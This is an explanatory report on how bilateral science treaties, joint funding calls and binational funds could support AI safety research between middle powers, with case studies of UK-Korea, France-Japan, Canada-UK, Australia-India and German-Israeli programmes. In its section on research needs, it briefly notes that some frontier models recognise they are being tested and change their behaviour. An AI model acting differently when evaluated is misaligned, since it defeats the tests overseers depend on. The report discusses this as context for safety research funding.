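# Bilateral science agreements as channels for AI safety research between middle powers

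## Middle powers, AI safety research and bilateral science agreements

A bilateral science and technology agreement is a treaty in which two governments set a framework for joint research, usually without committing money to it. States have signed such treaties since at least 1937, and pairs of countries have since added other arrangements, including memoranda between ministries, joint calls for research proposals, standing funds and shared laboratories. AI safety research, meaning work on making AI systems reliable and controllable and on measuring and limiting the harm they can do, is new to these arrangements and fits them awkwardly. Companies in the United States and China build most of the strongest models, so two governments from other countries have to study systems that somebody else owns, and it is not obvious what they gain by working as a pair. What they can do together depends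 mainly on what the research requires and how much of that they can promise each other.

### Which countries are middle powers

Here, a middle power is a state with economic or diplomatic weight, other than the United States and China. International relations scholars have never agreed on which states qualify. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a narrower test. A jurisdiction is an AI middle power if it currently hosts no frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models) but has a market, regional influence or regulation that gives it some control over how others deploy those models. Earlier writers had used the term for the most advanced economies outside the two leaders. Schwab and colleagues dropped that criterion because it would have excluded countries such as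 Kenya, Nigeria and Brazil, which are writing consequential AI rules.

The test depends on where a developer has its headquarters and whether published outside estimates put any of its models above 10²⁶ computing operations in training by 30 July 2026. That threshold comes from Senate Bill 53, a 2025 Californian law on frontier models. The sample consists of the European Union and nineteen countries, ranging from Peru and Kenya to Japan, Germany and Britain.

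Britain is the hardest of these to classify. Google DeepMind, one of the few frontier laboratories, has its head office in London but is owned by an American company. Britain is a middle power under the test only if the relevant headquarters is the parent company's, in California. A lawyer could dispute that, since British law applies to people and offices in London whoever owns them. The classification seems about right for research cooperation, because the British government doesn't own DeepMind's models and so can't lend them to a partner country. It does have many people near its ministries who know how such models work, which few other middle powers have.

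Mistral AI in Paris and Cohere in Toronto both train and release general-purpose models. Schwab and colleagues treat France and Canada as boundary cases but still count them as middle powers, because both companies' estimated compute is below 10²⁶ operations. However, training methods keep improving, so developers get a more capable model from the same amount of compute than they did a year or two before. A low compute figure is therefore weak evidence that a developer is behind, and a firm in either country could reach the frontier without exceeding that threshold. France and Canada probably still belong among the middle powers, but that judgment has to be based on what their companies' models can do. A safety team in Paris or Toronto can also ask a domestic developer for help, even if that developer's models are not the strongest in the world.

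### What the research needs

Technical work on AI safety falls into four broad areas. In risk assessment, researchers measure what a model can do and how it tends to behave, and estimate how likely and how severe any resulting harm would be. Development covers the work done before release, which includes specifying the desired behaviour, training a model towards it, and verifying that the training worked. Control means monitoring a system in use and intervening when it misbehaves. Societal resilience covers measures outside the model, such as channels for reporting incidents, faster repair of software flaws, and the screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

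For a funder deciding what to support with a partner country, the inputs a project needs are a better guide than these headings, because each heading includes both cheap and expensive work.

Much AI safety research needs only trained people, a moderate amount of computing and open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Researchers can retrain an open model to see whether its safeguards survive, try to remove dangerous knowledge from it and check whether that knowledge comes back, or examine its internal workings to find out why it gives the answers it does. Work on formal specification, proofs that a program meets its specification, and groups of interacting AI agents has similar needs. So do safety tests in languages other than English, to which two countries with different languages can bring language skills that a single laboratory may lack. Open-weight models trail the best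 closed ones by months rather than years, so findings on them are not out of date, though they may not carry over to the closed models.

Other questions concern the newest closed models. Some frontier models can recognise that they are being tested and change their behaviour, which undermines the test. Experiments on an older open model cannot establish how far a new closed model does this. An evaluator needs access to the closed model itself, and often more access than ordinary customers get, such as a version without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, or a view of its internal states. Only the developer can grant this access. Two governments can agree to request it, but their agreement does not oblige the company to provide it.

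Computing power is a more ordinary obstacle, since governments can buy it, but the cost rises steeply for research on how models are made. For example, one proposed safeguard is to keep weapons-related material out of a model's initial training data. To test this properly, a team must train large models from scratch, with and without the filter, whereas a team studying a finished model only needs to run it.

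Some AI safety research produces results that should not be published in full, such as studies of how much a model would help a novice make a pathogen, unpatched software vulnerabilities, and working methods for defeating a model's safeguards. Two countries that want to share such findings need cleared staff, secure premises and an agreed rule on who may read what, but science treaties developed around the open exchange of results.

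### Forms of agreement

The table lists five instruments governments can use for joint research, starting with the one that requires the least money and staff. Ranking them by legal force would give a different order, since the framework treaty is the most formal but costs the least to sign.

| Form | Who signs | Who pays | What is binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework treaty | Two governments | Nobody, until a further arrangement settles it | The treaty, though its duties are mostly to encourage, consult and meet |
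| Memorandum of understanding | Ministries, funding agencies or research bodies | Each signatory from its own budget, if at all | Normally nothing in law |
| Joint call | Research funders in each country | Usually each funder, for its own researchers | The grant contracts, once funders award them |
| Binational fund | Two governments | Both, into one standing fund | The founding agreement on contributions and governance |
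| Joint laboratory | Research institutions, often with ministries behind them | The institutions, the governments or both | The contract on staff, premises and results |

The treaty between Britain and South Korea, signed in Seoul on 14 June 1985 and printed in the UK Government's Treaty Series (1986), is a fairly typical framework treaty. In eight short articles, the two governments undertake to "encourage and develop co-operation" in science and technology, which may take the form of data exchanges, visits by researchers and graduate students, seminars or joint research. They also agree to encourage direct links between their universities and companies, and to set up a Mixed Committee of officials to consider proposals and review progress. The text specifies no field of science and no sum of money. The WZB Berlin Social Science Center's *Abschlussbericht B-STA-R*, the final report of a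 project that collected such treaties, describes them as legally binding records of plans to cooperate. *Tools for International Cooperation* (Boekholt 2019), a study for the European Commission, cites an EU working group that found none of the usual types strongly binding in law. Both descriptions are accurate, because the governments are legally bound but have committed to very little.

A memorandum of understanding ranks below a treaty, and its drafters take care to avoid treaty language. In the memorandum on industrial science that Britain's science ministry signed with Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, METI (2023), the two departments call themselves "Participants" and refer back to an agreement between their governments. The Government of Canada's memorandum with Chile likewise uses "Participants will" where a treaty would use "Parties shall". A memorandum can still affect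 scientists more directly than the treaty it accompanies. When Canada and South Korea signed their science treaty, Mitacs, a Canadian research-training organisation, signed a memorandum with Korea's National Research Foundation on the same occasion. According to Mitacs' *New agreement to strengthen Korean-Canadian research networks*, it allowed up to 50 graduate students from each country over three years to spend 16 to 24 weeks in the other.

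Agencies do not always wait for a government agreement before working with foreign counterparts. One of the European funders that contributed to Boekholt's study was preparing a joint call with a foreign agency without one. This matters for AI safety because the relevant staff often work at specialised institutes and funding agencies rather than foreign ministries.

In a joint call, funders in two or more countries issue one invitation for research proposals and choose the projects together or in parallel. Usually each country pays for its own researchers, an arrangement called matched funding, and the budgets need not be equal. Boekholt found that officials tolerated an imbalance in travel funding, but some objected to it in joint research projects, which need real investment from both sides. With a binational fund, governments pay into a standing body that they govern together, so they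 don't need to renegotiate each round. A joint laboratory goes further by committing staff and space. The UK-ROK Joint Engineering Biology Centre, which both governments fund, links Imperial College London with two Korean institutes, KAIST and the Korea Research Institute of Bioscience and Biotechnology.

### The usual clauses

Governments usually base new science treaties on earlier ones, so their contents are largely predictable. According to the Government of Canada's consultation page *It's Your Turn*, Canada used its existing agreements with India and China as the starting text for negotiations with Brazil and told the public to expect a very similar agreement.

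The British and Korean governments agreed to settle financial arrangements separately, in later programmes or contracts. Britain and Japan were a little more explicit in their treaty of 13 June 1994, which makes cooperation "subject to the availability of appropriated funds" and has the two sides bear costs "as may be mutually agreed", according to the bilingual text from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The agreement between Canada and the European Community, in the Government of Canada's treaty database, rules out any transfer of funds between the parties. Under all three agreements, scientists still have to find a funder at home.

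Provisions on intellectual property vary more. The 1985 Korean treaty has none. Under the Japanese one, either government may publish results that are not proprietary, and both must ensure "adequate and effective protection and fair distribution" of any rights that arise, but there is no formula for what is fair. This vagueness does little harm to most safety research, because the researchers want to give away the papers, tests and code they produce. Problems are more likely when a project depends on a company's unreleased model, because the company is not a party to the treaty and will want its own terms on what the researchers may disclose.

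The agreements encourage scientific exchange, but their visa provisions are weak. The two British treaties list visits by scientists among the forms of cooperation, but neither contains a visa clause. Canada and the European Community promised their best efforts to ease the entry of people and equipment, but only within existing law. A researcher with a place on a joint project still applies for a visa like anybody else and may be refused.

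Most of these treaties are easy to leave. The Korean treaty ran for three years and then renewed automatically each year unless a government gave three months' notice. The Japanese treaty ran for two years and continues until one side gives six months' notice. Both allow projects already under way to continue after the treaty ends, which is probably the most useful provision in either document for a scientist whose doctoral student is halfway through a thesis.

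Canada and South Korea have a separate treaty for classified military and defence information, in the Government of Canada's 2026 treaty series, with its own definitions and rules against unauthorised disclosure. An ordinary science agreement gives two safety teams no comparable basis for exchanging dangerous findings.

### How many there are, and what they have been for

For a long time nobody had counted these treaties, because each country kept its own records or none. *B-STA-R* (Rüffin, 2021) introduced a public dataset of 1,138 original agreements signed between 1937 and 2020, plus some follow-up treaties. The agreements come from the records of almost all the G20 and OECD countries, and the dataset links to the full text of more than 850. The WZB Berlin Social Science Center rates about 78% of the entries as highly reliable. The total counts every signed agreement equally, regardless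 of what it produced.

The dates of the agreements closely follow changes in diplomatic relations. Western and Eastern bloc countries signed more of them during the détente of the 1970s, and Western states signed another wave after 1990 with the newly independent countries of the former Soviet sphere. South Africa signed a series of them after the end of apartheid. China's early partners were communist allies, and its later ones reflect its split with Moscow and improved relations with the West. Rüffin leaves open whether the treaties affected who worked with whom. The pattern fits the suspicion that governments often sign them to mark a friendship.

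In an earlier study, *Science and Technology Agreements in the Toolbox of Science Diplomacy*, Rüffin and Schreiterer (2017) examined that suspicion directly. They mapped the agreements that Denmark, France, Germany, Switzerland, Britain, the United States and the European Union signed between 1961 and 2016, and interviewed practitioners. The number of treaties had grown greatly, but they found limited strategic use in the four negotiations they examined closely. The finding about strategic use rests on those four cases, not the whole sample, and they add that some clauses that look erratic make strategic sense once one knows the politics behind them. They also found that negotiators often wanted different things from the same agreement, which helps explain why the texts are so general.

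Boekholt's evidence is closer to what a ministry would want to know before signing. Officials from 14 European countries described agreements they thought had succeeded and others they thought had failed. The sample is small and the officials were judging their own work, but the comparison is useful because the two groups of agreements looked similar on paper. The successes included nine treaties between governments and four memoranda, the failures included seven treaties and five memoranda, and the stated objectives were sometimes identical. Successful agreements had researchers on both sides who wanted to work on the same subjects, and agencies that got on with each other and had the staff to follow up. Political backing and budgets also mattered, but officials named them less often because the money frequently came from the agencies' ordinary programmes. The most common explanation for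 failure was that politicians had signed for diplomatic reasons, often quickly, with no clear idea of what should follow. Most of the failed agreements had no joint committee and no budget. Two countries reported one success and one failure with the same partner, so the choice of partner alone cannot explain those failures.

Officials call dormant agreements "empty shells" and disagree about how much harm they do. Ministries tend to see them as keeping open the option to cooperate later, while the agencies that have to keep up the correspondence are more concerned. Even a working agreement can be expensive to run relative to its size. A 2013 evaluation of Austria's bilateral agreements, which Boekholt cites, put administrative costs at about one euro for every four euros of research funding, largely because the funding was so modest. A small AI safety programme would have similarly high relative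 costs unless it could share the staff and procedures of a larger one.

The British-Korean treaty shows that a science agreement can lie dormant for decades and still be useful. In November 2023, during a state visit to London, the two governments announced an arrangement to "update and reboot" it, according to the technology news site DIGIT (2023). The new science and technology agreement included a commitment to cooperate on safe and responsible AI, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation. On 12 November 2024, officials held what the UK Government's joint statement with South Korea (2024) calls the first meeting of the Mixed Committee, 39 years after the treaty had provided for one. The science ministries attended, along with the health and energy ministries, the main research funders and the Royal Society. The statement singles out five fields for cooperation: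 engineering biology, semiconductors, fusion and clean energy, quantum technologies, and health research. AI safety is not among them, which may mean only that officials were already handling it through the two countries' AI safety institutes.

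## Joint funding calls and binational research funds

The treaty between Britain and South Korea provides no money, so scientists who want to work together under it must find funding elsewhere. They usually apply to a joint call, where each country's agency pays its own researchers. Agencies in Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Japan have run such calls for AI since 2019, though little of the funded work was safety research. Some pairs of governments have instead put capital into a shared foundation, which costs more at the start and is much harder to close.

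### From theme to final report

In April 2026 the French National Research Agency (ANR) and the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST) opened a joint call that follows the usual stages, beginning with agreement on a theme. Under a framework agreement from December 2017, the agencies open parts of CREST, a Japanese programme for team research on national priorities, to French partners. The two areas for 2026 are the coexistence of humans and AI, and the mathematics of prediction and control (JST, 2026). The 2025 areas included semiconductor devices (JST, 2025). French researchers therefore choose from a Japanese list that can change considerably from year to year. The 2026 call was open for eight weeks, a short time to find a partner abroad and plan five years of work.

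The call text sets out who may apply and how the agencies will judge proposals. The French conditions allow companies to take part as long as at least one French partner is a research organisation (ANR, 2026). Seven years earlier, the same two agencies and the German Research Foundation (DFG) had stricter rules. Their *Trilateral call for proposals on Artificial Intelligence* (ANR, DFG and JST, 2019) barred companies from receiving funding and required outside partners to bring their own. A large AI developer could afford to join a safety project on those terms, but a start-up that builds testing tools might not be able to.

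For the Japan-France joint call, the French and Japanese project leaders write one proposal in English, and each submits it to their own national agency. The title, partners, work plan and division of tasks must be identical in both submissions. According to JST's *Q & A of Japan France Joint call based on CREST program* (2026), nobody may change the proposal after it has been submitted to ANR.

France's ANR and Japan's JST then review the proposal separately. An ANR committee ranks the proposals, while JST's reviewers interview the Japanese project leader. The French leader need not attend. The agencies compare their results and fund a project only if both agree. In France, a defence and security office at the research ministry also gives an opinion on projects with partners from outside the European Union. A negative opinion rules a project out, and the office doesn't tell the applicants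 why. This check matters more for AI safety than for most fields, because a study of how to defeat a model's safeguards could raise security concerns.

Each agency also pays only its own country's team. ANR gives the French team at most €500,000 over five years, and JST gives the Japanese team at most 300 million yen over five and a half. The agencies valued the Japanese maximum at about €2.4 million in 2019. The yen has fallen since then, but the Japanese team can still receive far more than the French team. Each team spends its money in its own country under its agency's rules, and the two must sign an agreement on who owns the results.

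Nobody has authority over the whole project once it is running. JST manages its teams closely and ANR mostly doesn't, so if the French group falls behind, JST contacts ANR and tries to resolve the problem. JST's evaluation also covers the French work but relies on reports written by the Japanese researchers. ANR evaluates independently and may reach a different verdict on the same project. In the 2019 call, the three agencies handled this better by requiring one final report from all the partners, in addition to the national ones, and meetings of all the funded teams at the start and end.

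### Where matched funding breaks

Matched funding is popular with governments because no taxpayer's money goes abroad. Its main weakness is that a project needs two approvals. If each agency funded a quarter of the proposals it received, a joint proposal's chance of success would be one in four if their reviewers always agreed, but only one in sixteen if their verdicts were unrelated. Real reviewers fall in between, so a joint proposal has worse odds than an equally good domestic one unless the agencies set aside money for joint projects.

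The French-Japanese call does nothing to offset this risk. JST treats joint and domestic proposals equally, allows each Japanese leader only one application, and will not let a team switch to the domestic competition after submitting to ANR. A Japanese safety researcher with good colleagues at home therefore has a reason to stay out of the joint call. Those who enter are probably the researchers who most need a foreign partner, which may be the right outcome, but it keeps the number of applications down.

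Unequal budgets are a more manageable problem. In the 2019 Canada-UK AI Initiative, a British team could receive up to £625,000 and a Canadian team up to C$520,000, less than half as much at the exchange rate of the time (Canadian Institutes of Health Research, *Canada-UK Artificial Intelligence Initiative*, 2019). The British figure included overheads, so the gap in research money was smaller than it looks. The difference can still shape a project, because the better-funded side hires more people and tends to do most of the work.

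Differing calendars also delay joint projects. Each agency has its own committee dates and budget year, and a project can't start until the slower side is ready. Adding countries makes this worse, since each one brings another approval and timetable.

The lead-agency procedure replaces two reviews with one. One funder assesses the joint proposal under its own rules, and the other uses that assessment to make its own decision. DFG and the Israel Science Foundation (ISF) adopted this procedure in September 2025 for projects in every field, with DFG always leading. According to DFG's *Funding Opportunity for Joint Israeli-German Basic Research Projects* (2025), researchers can apply at any time and the agencies aim to support the top 20 percent of proposals.

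This arrangement suits a new subject like AI safety because nobody has to persuade two agencies to choose it as a theme. A German-Israeli team with an idea for testing models can apply, but there is no separate budget, so it competes with every other proposal the two agencies receive. ISF accepts DFG's review but does not promise funding, so a project with a good assessment can still fail if ISF does not approve it or lacks the money. Neither agency will fund half a project. Timing also remains a minor problem, because Israeli applicants have to register once a year for a procedure that otherwise has no deadlines.

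### Two AI calls from 2019

Seven funders, three Canadian and four British, opened the Canada-UK AI Initiative on 21 June 2019. Each project needed a leader in each country, with equal responsibility. According to *Canada-UK Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2019), from Canada's Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council, teams also had to combine at least two of three domains: the social sciences and humanities, health and biomedicine, and natural science and engineering. Each team submitted a single proposal through the British online system, whereas ANR and JST require double submission. Full proposals were due on 12 September, less than twelve weeks after the launch.

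On 24 February 2020, the Canadian and UK governments announced ten winning teams. The Government of Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom collaborate on responsible artificial intelligence* (2020) reports funding of about C$5 million and £5 million over three years. At the exchange rate in the call, this is roughly C$13.5 million, close to the C$14 million on offer. The agencies had planned to begin funding on 1 February, so they were nearly on time. They took eight months from launch to award, which is quick for seven funders.

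Very little of the research was about AI safety in today's sense. Seven of the ten projects listed in the Government of Canada's *Canada-UK Artificial Intelligence Initiative* concern health or medicine, including a robot to distract children during painful procedures and a microsurgical system for collecting stem cells from the brain. The clearest safety project studied how AI introduces bias into job advertising and hiring, and how to reduce it. Another set out to correct genetic risk scores that work better for people of European ancestry, which on a generous reading is research on limiting harm from a predictive tool. A project that used AI to detect abusive language addressed harm done by people rather than by AI. A psychiatric project also aimed to develop a mathematical theory of "artificial selves", which might one day be relevant to how AI agents behave. None of the ten set out to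 test whether a general-purpose model does what its developers intend.

The funders had not asked for research on controlling general-purpose models. In their call, they promised "responsible AI", economic benefits and work across disciplines, and calling for work across disciplines favours projects that apply AI to another field. Few academics worked on controlling general-purpose models in 2019, so the funders might have struggled to fill ten places if they had limited the call to that subject. Even so, they got roughly what they asked for, and a government that wants safety research from a joint call will have to ask for it explicitly.

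The French-German-Japanese call took longer to prepare. More than 350 experts met at a three-country symposium on AI in November 2018, and the agencies signed their agreement in Tokyo on 16 April 2019, according to ANR (2019). The call was open from 30 July to 25 October. Its themes ranged from data mining to computer vision, and the item closest to safety was on human-centred methods, including "trusted AI", fairness and ethics. The agencies appointed a joint review panel with four reviewers from each country. A joint panel avoids contradictory verdicts from three separate reviews, though each agency still had to approve every project.

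ANR, DFG and JST had planned to decide in March 2020. Because of the pandemic, the panel met online on 2 September instead, and the projects began on 16 November, nineteen months after the signing in Tokyo. According to DFG's *Cooperation with Partners in France and Japan* (2020), the agencies chose nine of 36 proposals and gave them about €7 million over three years, including about €2.4 million from DFG for the German teams. Each project received an average of about €260,000 per country, or less than €90,000 a year, which in Germany probably pays for one researcher and some travel.

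One of the nine projects was plainly close to AI safety. Researchers at the Free University of Berlin, Sorbonne University and Japan's National Institute of Informatics proposed "Real-Time Compliance Mechanisms for AI", which would mean checking that a system follows the rules while it runs. Another project studies how computers understand and create three-dimensional scenes, although its title includes "towards Safer AI". The others covered topics such as assistive robots, drug side effects and mental training for older people. Across both calls, two of the nineteen projects were clearly safety research under a broad definition, and a generous reader might add two or three more.

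A joint call can also build capacity indirectly, by keeping researchers in a field until a more relevant grant comes along. Linglong Kong, a statistician at the University of Alberta, led the Canadian half of the hiring-bias project. In February 2026, Kong won one of four Canadian grants for research on alignment (methods for making AI systems act as people intend) under a funding coalition led by the UK AI Security Institute. Kong is studying whether corrective training can reliably stop a deployed model from drifting away from its intended goals (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). The three other Canadian winners, Zhijing Jin, Yonatan Kahn and Bei Jiang, did not lead any of the Canada-UK projects.

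Kong's case is encouraging but weak evidence that the Canada-UK money made a difference. A researcher good enough to win both grants would probably have stayed in AI anyway, and the new project draws on statistical training that Kong already had. The second grant also doesn't depend on Monideepa Tarafdar of Lancaster University, the British partner from the first. To learn whether the money mattered, one would also have to follow the applicants who narrowly missed it.

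### The Australia-India Strategic Research Fund

Australia and India have run joint calls through their Strategic Research Fund since 2006. The fund has held 16 rounds and supported more than 370 activities, with grants ranging from A$5,065 to A$3.5 million, according to the Australia India Institute's *Strategies for Joint Funding Success*. The smallest grants would cover little more than a visit or a workshop.

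Despite its name, the Australia-India fund works much like a series of joint calls. The two governments agree on priorities and manage it together, but each pays its own researchers from its own budget. Applicants apply separately in each country under the same title. In Round 16, Australian teams could ask for A$200,000 to A$1 million. *Australia-India Strategic Research Fund (AISRF) Guidelines for Round Sixteen 2025* (2025), issued by India's Department of Science and Technology, set the ceiling for the Indian side at 7 to 8 million rupees, then roughly A$130,000 to A$150,000. Wages are lower in India, so the difference in what each team can do is smaller than the difference in funding.

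In August 2017 Australia's industry department commissioned the consultancy Social Compass to evaluate the fund's work from 2013 to 2017. Social Compass reviewed documents, ran an online survey and interviewed stakeholders. Its evaluation, *The Australia-India Strategic Research Fund*, reports that participants were very satisfied, that Australian researchers had gained access to important international datasets, and that there was little collaboration with business. On average a project employed about 16 full-time staff, 5.3 of them in Australia. Most of these findings rely on what grant holders said about their own grants, and they had an interest in seeing the fund continue.

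The most useful finding is that very few unsuccessful applicants found other money and went ahead, which suggests that the fund paid for research that would not otherwise have happened. This is a rough test of additionality, because rejected proposals may have been weaker and so less attractive to any funder, and the researchers presumably did other things with their time. But it is a better test than asking successful applicants what they thought of the fund, and any agency that keeps its list of rejected applicants can easily repeat it.

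The evaluation contains two contradictory findings on value for money. In one, Social Compass concludes that value for money "cannot be easily assessed", because nobody had collected data on commercial results and public benefits. In the other, it concludes that the fund "represents value for money in efficiently meeting its objectives". The two can be partly reconciled if the second is only about running the fund cheaply and building relationships. But the department's only performance indicator was the number of completed projects that reported stronger international relationships. Social Compass itself says this measure cannot demonstrate value for money, so the more cautious finding is more credible.

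A self-reported stronger relationship is a poor indicator, because almost any team that has worked with foreign colleagues for three years will report one. For AI safety, a funder would want to count outcomes that outsiders can check, such as tests that other laboratories have adopted, flaws that developers have fixed, or doctoral students who stayed in the field. Social Compass recommended adding quantitative reporting to the department's case studies, and found that project files already held much of the data.

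The Department of Industry, Science and Resources published the evaluation in *Australia-India Strategic Research Fund* (2019), which lists the favourable findings but leaves out the problem with measuring value. By then Australia had committed more than A$85 million over 16 years, a little over A$5 million a year.

The two most recent rounds show how much the chosen priorities matter for a subject like AI. The table lists the priorities and grant sizes for each round. The Round 15 entries come from the University of Queensland's *Australia-India Strategic Research Fund Collaborative Research Projects* (2023), and the Round 16 entries come from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Aus-India research collaboration to solve mutual challenges* (2025).

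| | Round 15 (2023) | Round 16 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | AI and machine learning; new and renewable energy; urban mining and electronic waste | Critical minerals processing; quantum computing and communications; remanufacturing and recycling |
| Biotechnology | Antimicrobial resistance; RNA vaccines and therapies | Biomanufacturing; agricultural biotechnology; RNA vaccines and biotherapeutics |
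| Australian grant per project | A$500,000 to A$1 million | A$200,000 to A$1 million |

AI was a priority in Round 15 but not in Round 16 two years later, so a team that needed longer to prepare an AI proposal would have had no heading to submit it under. The change made less difference than one might expect, because both rounds funded AI as a tool for agriculture. Round 15 funded five projects worth A$3.8 million in total. The AI project, a University of Sydney platform for monitoring carbon storage in soil, received A$673,841, according to InnovationAus' *$4m in research grants deepen India innovation ties*. Round 16 also funded five projects, worth A$3.76 million, including one that uses AI and genome editing to help rice tolerate heat. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources announced that round under the title *Australia and India back new AI and tech projects delivering real-world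 impact*.

A safety proposal would have faced other difficulties under the Indian guidelines. Thirty percent of the marks are for a project's ability to apply its results, commercialise them and contribute to economic growth. A team that plans to give away a set of safety tests would find it hard to earn these marks, although it could argue that companies need such tests before they can sell their products. The Indian side will also pay for computer hardware only if it is reserved for the project, which rules out a share of a university's computing cluster. These rules make sense for a fund with commercial aims, but the two governments would need to relax them for AI safety.

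The fund also tends to support people who already know each other. Most of the successful teams that the Australia India Institute describes had worked together before. A University of South Australia engineer who won a grant in 2020 for research on storing heat had met the Indian partner at a conference twenty years earlier. AI safety is too young to have many partnerships like that, so two countries starting a programme would do well to pay for visits and small workshops first, with grants about the size of the fund's smallest.

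### What an endowment changes

The German-Israeli Foundation for Scientific Research and Development (GIF) is a binational fund. According to GIF, the two countries' science ministers established it by agreement in 1986, and both parliaments made it a separate legal entity. Germany and Israel contributed equally to its capital. Under its rules (GIF, 2023), the foundation spends the interest on grants, scientific meetings and its own administration. The capital is €204 million according to the rules and €211 million according to *Israel*, published by the German research ministry (BMBF).

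GIF's endowment protects it from annual budget negotiations, whereas the Australia-India fund has depended on renewals such as the four-year extension in Australia's 2018 budget. Social Compass suggested considering permanent funding for that reason. Newer programmes are even more exposed. The coalition that funded Kong's grant awarded more than £27 million in its first round, and the UK AI Security Institute then told researchers in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme in 2026 was unlikely.

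The two governments' research ministries can still influence what GIF does, though they have given up the power to cut off its funding. Cogeril's *German-Israeli Foundation for Scientific Research and Development (GIF)* reports that the board of trustees has equal numbers from each country and includes people from the ministries as well as leading scientists. The foundation follows DFG's selection procedures, so the process is familiar to German applicants at least. Because the money comes from a single fund, a project no longer needs a second agency to find matching funds.

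The ministry counts more than 1,400 joint GIF projects and about 500 grants to young scientists since 1986, while Cogeril gives a total of more than 2,000 projects. But funding does not guarantee willing partners. Cogeril's *40th anniversary of GIF* (2026) reports that Gur Alroey, president of the University of Haifa, said at the 2026 anniversary meeting that Israeli researchers do not find German partners easily.

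A permanent fund also ties up a lot of money. Each percentage point of interest on €211 million yields about €2.1 million a year. Before administrative costs, that pays for seven grants at the current maximum of €300,000, so the programme grows and shrinks with interest rates. Two countries that wanted €2 million a year for AI safety, and expected to earn 3 percent, would have to set aside about €67 million permanently. Spending that money directly over five years would support more than €13 million of research a year. Because AI safety is urgent, direct spending looks better unless the governments seriously doubt that their successors will keep funding the research.

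GIF's 2026 call is about AI, which shows that an old foundation can take up a new subject without a new treaty. University of Tübingen's *GIF* (2026) lists one topic on advancing or applying AI in science and engineering and another on AI's effects on knowledge and society. Neither names AI safety, though a project on controlling AI systems would fit the first. According to Cogeril's *Pre-Announcement GIF 2026 Call*, researchers submitted short proposals by 15 October 2026, and those who pass the first stage have four more months, until 15 February 2027, to send full ones.

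### Recent calls that name AI safety

The ANR-JST call of 2026 comes closest to a government-funded bilateral call for AI safety research. The description of its human-AI area, which ANR attached to the French rules, warns that advanced AI, if it develops unchecked, might act unexpectedly and cause a "loss of human control". It says researchers must ensure qualities including safety, reliability and fairness. The suggested topics include codes of conduct and "common sense" that would keep AI systems from threatening people, and methods for managing and controlling large groups of AIs.

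These are real safety problems, and few academic groups could have studied the second when the three-country call opened in 2019. But they appear in a longer list of topics about collaboration between people and machines. A team could win funding for a project on how humans and AI reach shared understanding, or on designing better group decisions, without doing any safety research. The agencies also recommend that teams include social scientists, which suits work on how people come to depend on AI better than technical work on a model's internals. How much safety research the call funds will depend on which proposals France and Japan choose. JST expected to announce the results in September 2026, with projects starting in October or later.

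Unlike the older calls, this one allows teams to revise their targets at JST's interim evaluation if AI has moved on, which matters a good deal in a five-year project. The amounts are also reasonable. A French team can receive nearly twice the average French award in 2019, but over five years instead of three, so the annual sum is only slightly higher.

Other agencies have recently tied AI to a particular industry. In 2026 JST and the National Research Council Canada invited proposals on AI and automation in agriculture, according to JST (2026). ANR and South Korea's National Research Foundation chose AI and biotechnology for 36-month projects, according to the grants website fundsforNGOs. Both pairs include countries with an AI safety institute, and either call could have included a safety theme without a new agreement. AI safety mostly lacks the established ministries and industries that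 speak for agriculture and biotechnology when agencies choose themes.

The call that names AI safety most directly comes from a charity rather than an agreement between governments. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* invites research on the risks that arise when many AI agents, working for different people and companies, interact. The foundation's partners are Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, Google.org and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, the only public funder among them.

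## What agreements have measurably changed in joint research

Counting papers with authors in both countries before and after they sign an agreement is the easiest way to check whether it increased cooperation, but a rise proves little. The count would probably go up even if the agreement did nothing, because researchers almost everywhere write more papers with foreign colleagues than they did twenty years ago, and governments tend to sign agreements with countries whose scientists already work with their own.

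### What would have happened anyway

Evaluators try to measure additionality, the part of an outcome that would not have happened without the programme. They cannot observe it directly, so they estimate it by comparing participants with similar countries, teams or projects that had no agreement. Selection makes this difficult, because those that sign agreements or win grants already differ from those that don't.

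Suppose two countries published 100 joint papers a year before they signed a science agreement and 150 a year five years later. If similar pairs of countries without an agreement went from 100 to 130 over the same period, the agreement accounts for about 20 of the 50 extra papers. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It works only if both groups would have grown at the same rate without an agreement, and that assumption fails if the governments signed because cooperation was already growing unusually fast.

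A gravity model provides another comparison by predicting how many papers two countries should write together from the size of their research systems, the distance between them and whether they share a language. The analyst then checks whether pairs with an agreement write more than predicted. However, friendly political relations can lead to both an agreement and more joint papers, and this model doesn't account for them.

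There is good evidence that countries select research partners by reputation. Whetsell and Yang (2026), in *Co-evolution of the global research collaboration network and the performance of nations*, followed 172 countries from 1993 to 2022 and measured their scientific performance by citations. Their statistical model separates the effect of performance on the choice of partners from the effect of collaboration on performance. Performance mattered more for new ties between distant countries and less for those between countries with a common language. Whetsell and Yang suggest that people know less about researchers far away and use citation records as a signal. If so, well-cited work by two distant partners is partly a result of how they chose each other.

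### Grants with and without an agreement

Henrique, Salles-Filho and colleagues (2023), in *Does international R&D cooperation under institutional agreements have a greater impact*, used records from 1990 to 2018 from the São Paulo Research Foundation, a public funder in Brazil. They compared international collaborations funded under a cooperation agreement with international collaborations funded without one. This is much better than comparing international projects with domestic ones, because it removes any advantage that comes simply from having a foreign partner.

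Projects under agreements did significantly better on citations, number of co-authored papers and h-index. (A researcher has an h-index of 20 if 20 of their papers have at least 20 citations each.) But Henrique and colleagues found no significant difference in scholarly output (papers) or technological output (inventions).

The Brazilian team suspects that institutions give more money, staff and materials to projects under an agreement, according to Horizons' *What international collaboration really brings*. It also points out that these projects typically involve whole teams rather than individual researchers, which may increase commitment. The team wants more research before drawing a firm conclusion.

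Selection could explain much of the difference in citations. Papers by large teams tend to be cited more, whoever funds them. Many agreements also require two funders to approve a project, so weak proposals are less likely to be funded. Selection is a particular problem for the h-index, which builds up over a career, so a high one may show only that established researchers won the grants. Timing could matter too, since funders have signed more agreements in recent years, when international co-authorship was already more common.

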